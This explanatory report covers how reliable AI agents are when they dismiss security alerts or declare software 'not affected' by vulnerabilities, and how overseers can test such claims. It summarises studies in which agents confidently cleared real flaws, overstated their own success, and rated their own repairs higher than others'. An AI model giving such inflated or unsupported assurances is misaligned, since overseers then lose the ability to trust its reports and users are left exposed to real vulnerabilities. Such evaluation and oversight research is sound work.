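If 5% of alerts are real, a team that tolerates errors in at most 1% of "not affected" verdicts could rely on Claude Opus 4.6 but not on GPT-5.5. In a queue of 1,000 alerts with 50 real ones, GPT-5.5 would miss about 14 real alerts and correctly clear about 914 harmless ones. Claude would miss about six but raise about 108 false alarms, three times as many as GPT-5.5.

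The calculation assumes that *R* and *F* stay the same in the new queue, but they may not. VEX-Bench contains only vulnerabilities for which someone proposed a change to the project. A raw scanner queue probably includes more alerts about libraries that the program plainly never uses, which are easier to clear. Its real cases could be easier or harder to spot than the benchmark's. A team using the formula needs its own estimates of *R*, *F* and the share of its alerts that are real.

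### Are newer models better?

The newest published results, from November 2026, show no improvement. Barsch and colleagues tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family and the open-weight Qwen 3.8, on 54 cases. In 18 cases, an attacker could exploit a vulnerable library through the application. In another 18, the library was vulnerable but the attacker could not exploit it, and in the other 18, the library had no known vulnerability.

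The agents could also answer "potentially affected", which Barsch and colleagues counted as "affected". Even with this generous rule, models working without a second agent to check their work caught between 35% and 74% of the exploitable cases. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the cheapest, caught the most. Claude Opus 5.5 caught 54%.

These figures imply that, among the 36 cases with a known vulnerability, "not affected" verdicts were wrong about 24% of the time for GPT-5.6 Luna, 34% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 43% for Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. Half of these cases were exploitable, so the fair comparison is with the 50% row in the table above, where GPT-5.5 has 22% and Claude Opus 4.6 has 12%. The newer models did worse even when compared at the same share of exploitable cases.

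That does not mean the models have become worse, because the tests differ in several ways. Nearly all of Barsch and colleagues' cases are large C and C++ programs, such as web servers and browsers, where build options and settings often determine whether a flaw matters. OpenAI's misuse filters also interrupted some of the GPT-5.6 runs.

The set-up also made it easy to analyse the wrong version of the code, because the agents received source repositories containing many versions and nothing forced them to examine the right one. Barsch and colleagues reviewed 32 assessments of exploitable cases by hand. In nine, the agent had analysed a newer, repaired version and concluded that the application was not affected. Gemma 4, for instance, examined OpenSSL 4.0 when the case concerned the vulnerable version 1.1.1m. At the models' average recall of about 60%, one would expect about 13 misses among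 32 cases, so this mistake may account for most of them. It is easy to prevent by giving the agent only the version that the product ships.

Other mistakes came from the agents' reasoning. In 37 of the 96 assessments that Barsch and colleagues reviewed, the agent treated a lack of evidence that the system was affected as evidence that it was not. Searching for a vulnerable call and finding none is evidence that the call is absent only if the search would have found it.

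The error rate depends on the agent's instructions as well as its model. Barsch and colleagues ran VEX-Bench's method on their own cases with Qwen 3.8. The agent correctly answered "not affected" in every case where the library was vulnerable but not exploitable, but it caught only 41% of the exploitable cases, compared with 57% under their own method. They suggest that VEX-Bench's agent favoured "not affected" because it did not have the library's source code. The rules for giving an intermediate answer may also have contributed. VEX-Bench's instructions allow "uncertain" only as "a true fallback, not a hedge", whereas Barsch and colleagues' method accepts "potentially affected" and counts it as a warning.

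The newer agents also often failed to say "not affected" when the library had no known vulnerability. Under Barsch and colleagues' method, six of the eight models correctly cleared fewer than 34% of these cases, often hedging or reporting a problem that did not exist. An agent can therefore waste an analyst's time on harmless libraries and still miss half of the exploitable ones.

### Agents that dismiss static-analysis alerts

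Agents also sort alerts from tools that search a program's own code for suspicious patterns. Dismissing one of these alerts has a similar effect to saying that a system is not affected by a known CVE in a dependency. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested three models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek Chat) in three harnesses (Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent).

One test used 50 alerts that the analysis tool CodeQL had raised in real Java projects. The researchers judged 31 to be false alarms and 19 to be real. The table shows five of the combinations, with counts calculated from the published percentages. Some totals fall short of 31 and 19, apparently because some runs gave no usable verdict.

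| Agent | False alarms dismissed | Real vulnerabilities dismissed | Dismissals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with OpenHands | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 | 30% |
| GPT-5 with Aider | 25 of 27 | 8 of 14 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with Aider | 23 of 30 | 4 of 19 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenHands | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 | 9% |
| DeepSeek Chat with OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 | 0% |

GPT-5 with OpenHands dismissed the largest share of the false alarms, 93.3%, but it also dismissed two-thirds of the real vulnerabilities. A team that judged the agents by the number of false alarms they removed would have picked the most dangerous one. Its dismissals were wrong 30% of the time, a small improvement on the 37.5% error rate of dismissing all 48 alerts without reading them.

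DeepSeek Chat with OpenHands dismissed no real vulnerabilities, but it removed only 38.7% of the false alarms. It made 12 dismissals, and an agent whose dismissals were wrong 20% of the time would still have about a 1 in 15 chance of getting all 12 right.

The labels are less certain than VEX-Bench's. Xiong and Zhang matched two of the alerts to known patches, and the first author judged the other 48, consulting other experts when in doubt.

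In a much larger test, the error rate depended strongly on the type of flaw. The OWASP Benchmark contains 2,740 small Java programs, 1,415 of which have a deliberately planted vulnerability. Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent was the best combination at removing false alarms, leaving 6.3% of the harmless programs flagged. When Xiong and Zhang ran it on the vulnerable programs, it completed 1,411 runs and dismissed the vulnerability in 314 of them, or 22%. Together, these results mean that about a fifth of its dismissals were wrong.

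Those mistakes were concentrated in a few categories:

| Type of flaw | Real vulnerabilities dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Insecure cookie setting | 50.0% |
| Weak cryptography | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

For the first three types, the agent can trace an attacker's input through the code to a dangerous operation. For the last three, it has to know that an algorithm or setting is unsafe and judge whether this matters. Xiong and Zhang suggest that the agent sometimes dismissed these alerts as mere advice on good practice, or assumed protections that did not exist. The 22% average therefore describes few individual verdicts, and the agent's dismissal of an SQL injection alert deserved much more trust than its dismissal of a weak-hashing alert.

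### A later test in C and C++

The models might have seen the Java projects during training. To rule this out, Xiong and Zhang collected 50 CodeQL alerts from five C and C++ projects. They used flaws that developers repaired between January and March 2026, at least ten months after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended. Two people labelled every alert independently and agreed on 43. The final labels were 22 false alarms and 28 real findings.

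Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent dismissed 21 of the 22 false alarms and one of the 28 real findings, so one of its 22 dismissals (4.5%) was wrong. On the Java alerts, five of its 23 dismissals were wrong.

The kind of alert probably explains much of the improvement. Many of the C and C++ alerts were about simple facts, such as whether a program ever uses a certain variable, which an agent can check by searching the files. Deciding whether an attacker could exploit a flaw is harder, so the 4.5% figure is weak evidence of how reliable "not affected" verdicts on CVEs are.

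Xiong and Zhang then removed the agent's abilities one at a time. When it could no longer open other files, its accuracy fell from 96% to 44%, but none of its ten dismissals was wrong. It answered "unknown" in the 26 cases it had previously got right and now missed. When it could no longer use tools to check its reasoning, such as its arithmetic, three of its 23 dismissals were wrong. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that an agent without enough information can withhold a verdict, while one that cannot check its reasoning may dismiss a real flaw.

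The model also did badly when it received all the files that the full agent had opened but had to answer in one step, dismissing only eight of the 22 false alarms. The full agent's advantage came from being able to follow up on one finding by looking for the next.

### How agents talk themselves into a verdict

Xiong and Zhang also studied 103 runs on the OWASP Benchmark in which an agent treated a false alarm as real. Often the agent assessed a different problem from the one in the alert. In the weak-cryptography cases, it noticed that the program showed error details to users and reported a real vulnerability, although the alert was about the encryption algorithm. In other runs, it assumed the worst possible attacker, or reacted to a suspicious function name without checking that the program had already made the data safe.

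These runs explain unnecessary alarms, not missed vulnerabilities. A flaw in an Android sound driver provides a better example of a wrong dismissal. In simplified form, the code copies a user's values into an array with 16 places, numbered 0 to 15:

```c
if (value > 16) return ERROR;
int n = value;
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = input[i];
```

The loop can write past the end of the array, even though the first line appears to prevent it. `value` is a 64-bit number that the user controls, and it can be negative. If the user supplies −4,294,967,279, the check passes because the number is less than 16. The second line then stores it in a 32-bit variable, which keeps only the lower half of the bits, so `n` becomes 17. The loop then writes to `items[16]`, one place past the end.

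*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that both an earlier AI filter and human reviewers overlooked this bug. The argument for dismissing it is short and cites a real line of code, but is wrong because of a type declared in another file. A reviewer who checked only whether the quoted line existed would have accepted the argument.

Li and colleagues tested this on 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. They ran GPT-5.5 three times on each warning in OpenAI's Codex harness, with access to the complete source code, and took the majority verdict. The agent dismissed 124 of the 160 false alarms and 18 of the 40 bugs, so about 13% of its dismissals were wrong. The majority vote did not remove these errors, presumably because the agent made the same mistaken argument in more than one run.

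The researchers then told the agent to prioritize not missing bugs and to keep a warning when in doubt. It dismissed seven fewer bugs and only one fewer false alarm, which cut the share of its dismissals that were wrong to about 8%. The instruction is worth adding, but the agent still dismissed 11 of the 40 bugs.

### What 85% agreement with humans leaves out

Companies that use such agents in daily work rarely publish how many real problems the agents dismiss. The software company Elastic pays outside researchers who report flaws in its products, and received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, that assesses each report and recommends whether to reject it, accept it, try to reproduce it or ask for more information. A second agent then challenges the assessment. The system agreed with the human decision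 on 85% of 764 past reports.

That figure means that the agent and the humans disagreed on about 115 reports. On its own, it doesn't show how many valid reports the agent would have closed, because the agent might have accepted all 115 when the humans had rejected them, or the reverse.

Two other published figures narrow the range a little. On a sample of 300 reports, Elastic raised the agent's accuracy from 75% to 84% and its precision from 52% to 68% by adding rules after each round of mistakes. Elastic also says that the agent rejects roughly 70% of reports at the first stage. If it did the same in the sample, it accepted 90 reports, and at 68% precision about 29 of those would be wrongly accepted. At 84% accuracy, the agent made 48 mistakes in all, so the other 19 would be valid reports that it rejected. That is 9% of its 210 rejections and nearly a quarter of all the valid reports.

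This is only an illustration, because the 70% comes from a different set of reports. If the agent had accepted 40% of the sample, about 5% of its rejections would be wrong, compared with about 12% if it had accepted 20%. Elastic could replace this guesswork with a count of the valid reports the agent rejected.

Elastic does describe one pattern of wrong rejections. When it ran the agent on its full history of more than 3,300 reports, the agent was too quick to reject reports of cross-site scripting. This problem had barely shown up in the sample of 300. Elastic then added examples and adjusted its thresholds for individual categories.

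Elastic gave the agent the past acceptance rate for each category of flaw and told it to demand stronger evidence where that rate was low. This improved agreement with past decisions more than any other change, but it may also reinforce past mistakes. If human analysts had been too quick to reject some category, the agent would learn to do the same, and its agreement score would rise.

The historical test also treats the human decision as correct, but some of the 115 disagreements may have been human errors. HackerOne, the platform that receives the reports, runs its own AI check first, and Elastic's agent sees only the reports that pass. A valid report that HackerOne's check stopped would not appear in the agent's results.

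A human at Elastic still makes the final decision on every report the agent assesses, so the company argues that the agent's accuracy affects "efficiency, not safety". This is true only if people examine the recommended rejections closely enough to notice the wrong ones. An engineer used to spend 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, and Elastic wants the agent's analysis to cut that to a few minutes. When Elastic described the system, it had been running for several weeks, and the company had not yet published the agent's accuracy on new reports.

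## Does an agent's stated confidence show which claims to doubt?

An agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to which of its claims are wrong. In a February 2026 study of coding agents, one model succeeded on 22% of its tasks but estimated its chance of success at 77% on average, and it was about as confident when it failed as when it succeeded. Applying this result to not-affected claims is an inference, because the study's tasks were code repairs and agents tested on VEX-Bench are not asked for a confidence figure.

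### Ten claims, three agents

A team could read a stated confidence of 95% as a probability and put it into the cost rule for dismissing alerts. That requires calibration, meaning that claims made at 95% are right about 95% of the time. Using the figures only to decide which claims to check first requires discrimination instead, meaning that wrong claims get lower figures than right ones.

Suppose three agents each make the same ten "not affected" claims, of which eight are right and two are wrong.

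| Agent | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% for all ten | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 100% for five right claims, 60% for three right and two wrong | 0 | 0.81 |
| C | 50% for the eight right claims, 40% for the two wrong | 0.48 | 1.00 |

The third column shows the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort the claims into bins of similar confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. They compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of claims that were right, and weight each gap by the bin's share of all claims:

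ECE = Σ (claims in bin / all claims) × |share right − average confidence|.

Agent C's eight right claims contribute 8/10 × |1 − 0.5| = 0.40, and its two wrong claims contribute 2/10 × |0 − 0.4| = 0.08, for a total of 0.48. A perfectly calibrated agent scores 0.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means no better than chance. Eight right and two wrong claims make 16 pairs of one right and one wrong claim. For Agent B, the right claim has higher confidence in ten pairs and the two claims tie in six, so the AUROC is (10 + 3) / 16, or 0.81.

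Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't show which two claims are wrong. Agent C's confidence figures are far too low, yet a team that checked its two least confident claims would find both mistakes. With Agent B, the team would have to check five claims to find both.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. The model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, a typical value for factual questions. To cut the errors among accepted answers to 5%, a user would have to discard 52% of the right answers as well. At those rates, a team with 100 "not affected" verdicts, 25 of them wrong, could accept only about 38, including two wrong ones, and would have to check the other 62, of which 39 were right. At an AUROC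 of 0.85, a user would still lose about 28% of the right answers, and the loss would drop below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

### How confident were coding agents in their repairs?

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test set of substantial changes to real software. The average task involved 107 lines of code in about four files, and a repair counted as successful if it passed automated tests. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 on 27% and Gemini 3 Pro on 22%. All three are older than the models that Shi and colleagues tested on VEX-Bench.

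A second agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. It could read and search the files but not change them or see the test results. Before the work began, it had only the task description and the repository. During the work, it saw the first agent's steps at the 25%, 50% and 75% marks. Afterwards, it saw the finished repair. In one variant of this last review, it was told to find bugs before giving an estimate.

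The table shows the average estimates before and after the work, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model and actual success rate | Before | After | After, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average in the table is too high. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher, whereas only 11% of the estimates for successful repairs were below 30%. The AUROC values are better evidence than these two percentages that the agents ranked repairs badly. None in the table is above 0.64, and most of the confidence intervals include 0.5 or come close to it. The percentages alone don't show poor ranking, since an agent that always answered 80% would produce 100% and 0%.

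Seeing the finished repair did not help the agents judge it. For all three models, the AUROC was lower after the work than before, although the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success because the repair depended on knowing the exact name of a setting in the browser engine. After seeing tidy code that appeared to handle this, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the repair failed.

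Agents' estimates of success usually fell as the work went on, but a drop did not indicate failure. Claude's average fell from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the last, which was below its true success rate. Its confidence fell slightly more on repairs that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). An overseer who stopped Claude whenever its confidence dropped sharply would have been at least as likely to stop a repair that was going to succeed as one that was going to fail. Only Gemini's estimates became better at ranking successful repairs above failed ones, with the AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

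### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

The bug-seeking instructions reduced overconfidence in all three models. The share of failed repairs given a 70% or higher chance of working fell from 72% to 45%. One task concerned an identifier missing from search results at Open Library, an online book catalogue. The ordinary reviewer saw that the repair added the identifier to the list of fields to fetch, and gave the repair an 85% chance of working. The bug-seeking reviewer followed the data further and found that a later function left the field out of the output. It estimated a 25% chance, and the repair did fail.

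Lower estimates can be no better at separating successful repairs from failed ones. If a reviewer takes the same amount off every estimate, the average moves closer to the true success rate but the ranking does not change. The new instructions had roughly this effect on GPT-5.2-Codex, lowering its estimates by 11 points on successful repairs and 12 points on failed ones. Its ECE improved from 0.42 to 0.30, but its AUROC did not.

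Kaddour and colleagues got a much better ECE for this model, 0.01, by keeping the ordinary review and applying Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts stated confidence into observed success rates. But the original estimates barely separated good repairs from bad ones, so the fitted curve must give most repairs a figure fairly close to the 35% average. Like Agent A's, the rescaled estimates are very well calibrated but give little help in finding the failures.

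The instructions lowered the other two models' confidence more on failed repairs than on successful ones (18 points versus 5 for Gemini, and 16 versus 8 for Claude). This suggests a real improvement in judgement, but neither difference is statistically significant. The bug-seeking review cost about $0.52 per repair instead of $0.23.

Another reason to be careful with gains from a new instruction is that they may not hold on new cases. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to audit C and C++ functions using notes from a static analyser, some of which were deliberately false. When a note falsely said that a safety check existed, detection of real vulnerabilities fell by up to 19 points. Notes that falsely said a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it. Telling the models to treat assurances as claims to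 verify seemed to gain 18 points, but the gain disappeared on new functions. It worked better to have the model check each note on its own in a separate step, then audit the function with the refuted notes in view. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second model was half as large and not significant.

### When all the models agree

Agreement between models can make a wrong estimate look more reliable. Before the repairs began, Kaddour and colleagues' three models all predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Most were presumably predictions of success on tasks that were too hard, since all three models were so optimistic. With the bug-seeking instructions, the models agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those predictions were correct.

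Using a reviewer from another company did not reliably fix the problem either. In a sample of 25 tasks, GPT rated its own repairs 23 points higher than Gemini's, which looks like favouritism, although GPT's repairs did succeed more often overall. Gemini rated GPT's repairs at 91% on average, 19 points higher than its own.

### From code repairs to "not affected"

Agents may not be as overconfident about not-affected claims as they were in these tests, because overconfidence depends on how hard the tasks are. One model averaged 77% confidence but succeeded only 22% of the time. The same confidence would have been too low for GPT-5.5 on VEX-Bench, where about 89.5% of its "not affected" verdicts were right.

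The poor ranking is more likely to carry over. Reviewing a sensible explanation of why some code is unreachable is much like reviewing a tidy repair. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence consistently exceeded their success with all three methods it tested. It suggests that agents tend to justify an action they have already committed to instead of criticising it. According to the paper, such scores are useful for ranking, but not as probabilities unless recalibrated. Many of Kaddour and colleagues' AUROC values are close to 0.5, which gives less reason to trust even the ranking.

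### Do models become more cautious when mistakes are costly?

Experiments with factual questions suggest that an agent will hardly adjust if a team tells it that missing a real vulnerability is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points and declining to answer earned nothing. By the same rule as for dismissing alerts, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least λ / (1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 99.

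Wang and colleagues varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100. The models' stated confidence barely changed, and they kept answering almost every question. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

The researchers then applied the rule themselves, withholding a model's answer whenever its stated confidence was too low. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this improved the scores of all ten models they list. With penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten models still scored below zero, the score for never answering. Although the rule was sound, the models were too confident for it to work well.

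A prompt can also make a model look cautious without making it responsive to risk. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. The prompt told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect, and abstention fell by 0.8 points. Similarly, if a security team adds an "unknown" option and gets many more unknowns, it can't conclude that the agent considered how harmful a wrong "not affected" would be.

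Larger models may respond more to the threshold. Moon cites an earlier test in which four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had always abstained.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Offering points for abstaining changes behaviour more than threatening a penalty does. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used the prompt to tell the model how many points each outcome was worth, but did not use the points to train it. Whenever the model abstained, they made it guess to see whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer. The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. The last column gives the confidence above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining.

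| Points for right, wrong, abstaining | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +0.4 | 48% | 10% | 70% |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | 47% | 9% | 99.4% |
| +1, −1, +40 | 78% | 32% | Answering never pays |

Multiplying the penalty for a wrong answer by 100 had no visible effect. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 had a large effect, but the model was still not calculating which response would earn the most points. It kept giving answers worth at most 1 point when saying "I don't know" would have earned 40.

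The complete I-CALM prompt also asks for a confidence figure and lists principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. With it, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions instead of 97%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. Keeping only the 56% of answers with the highest stated confidence did slightly better, with 32% wrong. The prompt did better than this ranking for the other two models, by a small margin for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a larger one for Llama 3 8B.

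A plain instruction may work better than a numerical penalty for mistakes. In the Android driver test, GPT-5.5 dismissed fewer real bugs when told to keep a warning if in doubt, which required no calculation.

### Confidence as commitment

A model's stated confidence may predict whether it will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked eight models to answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know", a choice it had not been told about beforehand. On average, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.16 higher for predicting this choice than for predicting correctness.

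That gap could arise simply because a model withholds every answer below a certain confidence. Its confidence would then predict very well whether it answers, even if the figure were only a rough estimate of correctness. To test this, Kumaran used the probabilities that four of the models had assigned to the answer options, which tracked correctness better than their stated confidence did. Kumaran removed everything in the stated confidence that these probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether a model answered, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but no longer predicted correctness (0.49).

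If agents behave the same way, a stated confidence of 95% in a "not affected" claim mainly indicates that the agent will repeat the claim when a reviewer asks whether it is sure. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' results, because confidence can predict which answers a model will withhold even if an announced penalty hardly changes how many it withholds.

### Can rescaling or training fix the scores?

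Rescaling is the easiest remedy, but it cannot improve the ranking. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the accuracy of the selected answers unchanged. In the ten-claim example, rescaling could turn Agent C's 50% and 40% into 100% and 0%, but it could not help rank Agent A's claims, because all ten have the same score. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) therefore tests separately whether a correction makes the probabilities more accurate and whether it leads to better decisions about what to review.

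Rescaling also needs cases with known answers that resemble the new cases. Moon rescaled models' confidence scores using one set of trivia questions and applied the result to PopQA. At a threshold of 75%, the models did worse than if they had never answered. When Moon swapped the two sets, the models were too cautious instead, which did less damage. In another test on one model, 100 labelled questions were too few to beat never answering, but 200 were enough. A security team could have the same trouble if it rescaled an agent's confidence using SQL injection alerts and then applied the result to weak hashing alerts, where Xiong and Zhang found far more wrong dismissals.

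Training can improve the ranking as well as the calibration. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on text games and simulated online shopping. At each step the model stated a probability *c* that it would eventually complete the task. Its reward included the term

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

where *Y* is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. This term is highest on average when the stated probability is accurate. If the true chance is 30%, stating 30% earns an average of 0.79, while stating 90% earns only 0.43.

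On recorded runs, training raised the AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85, depending on the environment. In a live household game, it reduced the ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12. Some of the improvement in ranking probably came from simple clues, because a predictor that used only the step number and output length did at least as well as the trained confidence in two of the three environments. After training, the model was also much better at recognising tasks it would fail than at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. A security team with a similar model would know that a codebase is difficult, but not which of several verdicts on it to reject.

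Other training has been less successful. Moon trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to state calibrated confidence, and two of them gave 29% for almost every answer, much like Agent A. Moon also trained copies to abstain according to a threshold, but they answered more questions at a strict threshold of 50% than at a looser one of 30% (31% of questions versus 17%). At 75% they answered only 1%, but this rose to more than 93% when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words. A copy trained on four thresholds instead of two followed the threshold more consistently, but the same request undid its caution too.

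Researchers can also predict success from a model's internal activity instead of its stated confidence. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, did this for three small coding models working on shell, database and Python tasks. Their better method in each setting had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for a score based on the probabilities the models gave their own output. These methods need labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models such as Claude and GPT do not have. By Yona and colleagues' estimate, a team using even the best of these scores would have to recheck more than a quarter of the right verdicts.

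### Good ranking, no detections

A model whose scores rank functions fairly well can still miss every vulnerability if the cutoff is wrong. *X-LocVul* (Le and Huynh, 2026) describes a system that includes a model for flagging vulnerable C and C++ functions. Le and Huynh chose the model's cutoff on one set of functions and then tested it on code from a later period. The model had an AUROC of 0.78 but flagged none of the vulnerable functions. Its accuracy was still 96.6%, because only 3.4% of the functions were vulnerable.

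The system's explanations were no more reliable. Two people rated the third model's explanations of 50 vulnerable functions. When the model was given only the function, 90% of its explanations contained unsupported claims. When Le and Huynh also gave it the correct line and type of flaw, the explanations cited better evidence, but 87% still contained unsupported claims.

Le and Huynh suggest letting such systems abstain, but they argue that developers must then test the abstentions too. A system can avoid mistakes by rarely answering, as with the "unknown" verdicts in static analysis. They recommend reporting how the error rate changes as the system answers fewer cases, and a "false-assurance rate" for confident outputs that rest on incorrect or unsupported evidence. They do not calculate this second rate themselves.

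For "not affected" verdicts, the false-assurance rate would differ from the false omission rate because it would leave out tentative verdicts and count correct verdicts with unsupported reasons as failures. On VEX-Bench, about six of GPT-5.5's 57 "not affected" verdicts were wrong, and another eight were correct but gave a different reason from the experts'. If the agent had been confident in all 57 and all eight reasons had been unsupported, its false-assurance rate would have been 14 of 57, or about 25%, compared with a false omission rate of 10.5%. Some of the eight reasons were defensible, so 25% is probably too high, but nobody can calculate the real rate without knowing how confident the agent was in each verdict.

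## How can an overseer check a single "not affected" claim?

An overseer can check a "not affected" claim by identifying a single finding that would disprove its reason, then looking for it. This works only if the claim names an exact version and a specific reason. The common standards do not require the author to supply any evidence. A successful attack on a test copy disproves the claim, but a failed attack is weak support for it, since an AI system in one test failed to exploit 28 of 40 real web application flaws.

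### What the claim has to contain

CISA's minimum requirements for a VEX document cover most of what a reviewer needs, but they allow the product to be identified imprecisely and don't require evidence.

| What a reviewer needs | What CISA requires |
|---|---|
| The exact version | A product identifier, which may cover a range of versions or a whole product line |
| The vulnerability | One identifier, with a description or a link to one |
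| Someone responsible | A person or an organisation |
| The date | When the author first issued the statement and last updated it |
| The reason | One of the five justifications, or an explanation in free text |
| The evidence | Nothing; notes on how the author reached the verdict are optional |

A supplier could meet these requirements with one statement about everything it sells, but no reviewer could test that statement. CISA also allows much narrower identifiers, such as a commit (a saved snapshot of the source code) or a hash (a fingerprint computed from a file). The sample document from OpenVEX, a format for these statements, identifies a package of the program Git by its version, package release and processor type.

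The main formats differ in whether they require a reason and which standard reasons they offer. OpenVEX requires a standard justification or a written explanation with every "not affected" status, as Chainguard's *What is OpenVEX* explains. The VEX profile of CSAF, a format for security advisories, has the same rule. CycloneDX, a format for software inventories, makes the reason optional but offers nine standard reasons instead of five. Stella Ops' *Trust Algebra and Lattice Engine Specification* (2025) lists the nine, which include separate reasons for flaws that need a particular setting, an extra dependency or a certain environment.

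A tool can also drop the reason when it exports or imports a claim. DevGuard, a tool for managing vulnerability findings, includes the standard justification when it exports a decision to OpenVEX or CSAF, but leaves it out of its CycloneDX files. When it imports a supplier's CSAF file, it keeps the free text and drops the justification. A reviewer should therefore read the original statement rather than a converted copy.

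A complete statement may still contradict itself. Chainguard's guide includes a made-up example with the justification `component_not_present` and the explanation that a custom patch removed the vulnerable code. If the patch removed only that code, the component is still there, and the justification should be `vulnerable_code_not_present`. A reviewer can catch this kind of mistake just by comparing the two fields.

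Automatically written statements also need checking for placeholders. The Go tool govulncheck can produce an OpenVEX file, and in Go's source code the author defaults to "Unknown Author" and the product to "Unknown Product". If nobody replaces these defaults, no one has taken responsibility for the claim and readers can't tell which program it covers.

### What would refute each reason

| Reason given | One finding that would refute it |
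|---|---|
| `component_not_present` | A copy of the library in the shipped product |
| `vulnerable_code_not_present` | The faulty code in the shipped copy of the library |
| `vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path` | One run of the product that executes the faulty code |
| `vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary` | One route by which an attacker's input can trigger the flaw |
| `inline_mitigations_already_exist` | One way around the protection, or a setting that turns it off |

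A system may be unaffected even if a reviewer refutes the reason given. For example, the reviewer may find a library that the author said was absent, yet the program may never call it. But the author then has to give a different reason and support it with different evidence.

**The component is absent.** The best evidence is the contents of the finished product, because the project's list of dependencies may not match what customers receive. A library on the list may be there only for testing, or the build may discard it. CISA describes a container image (a packaged program with its supporting files) whose base layer includes the `sudo` command, which a later layer removes. It is more dangerous when a library is present but not on the list. For VEX-Bench, Shi and colleagues accepted this reason only after inspecting every dependency file and any library code copied into the project.

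**The faulty code is absent.** A version number can make fixed code look vulnerable or vulnerable code look fixed. Linux distributions often add a security fix to an old release without changing the upstream version number. For example, DevGuard cites Debian's package `openssl 1.1.1n-0+deb11u4`, which contains a fix although scanners read its version as vulnerable. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses the opposite problem, in which developers fix a project's main branch but the released version lacks the fix. An agent that reads the main branch would wrongly clear the release, as some agents did in Barsch and colleagues' tests. The reviewer should compare the security patch with the exact code that the product ships.

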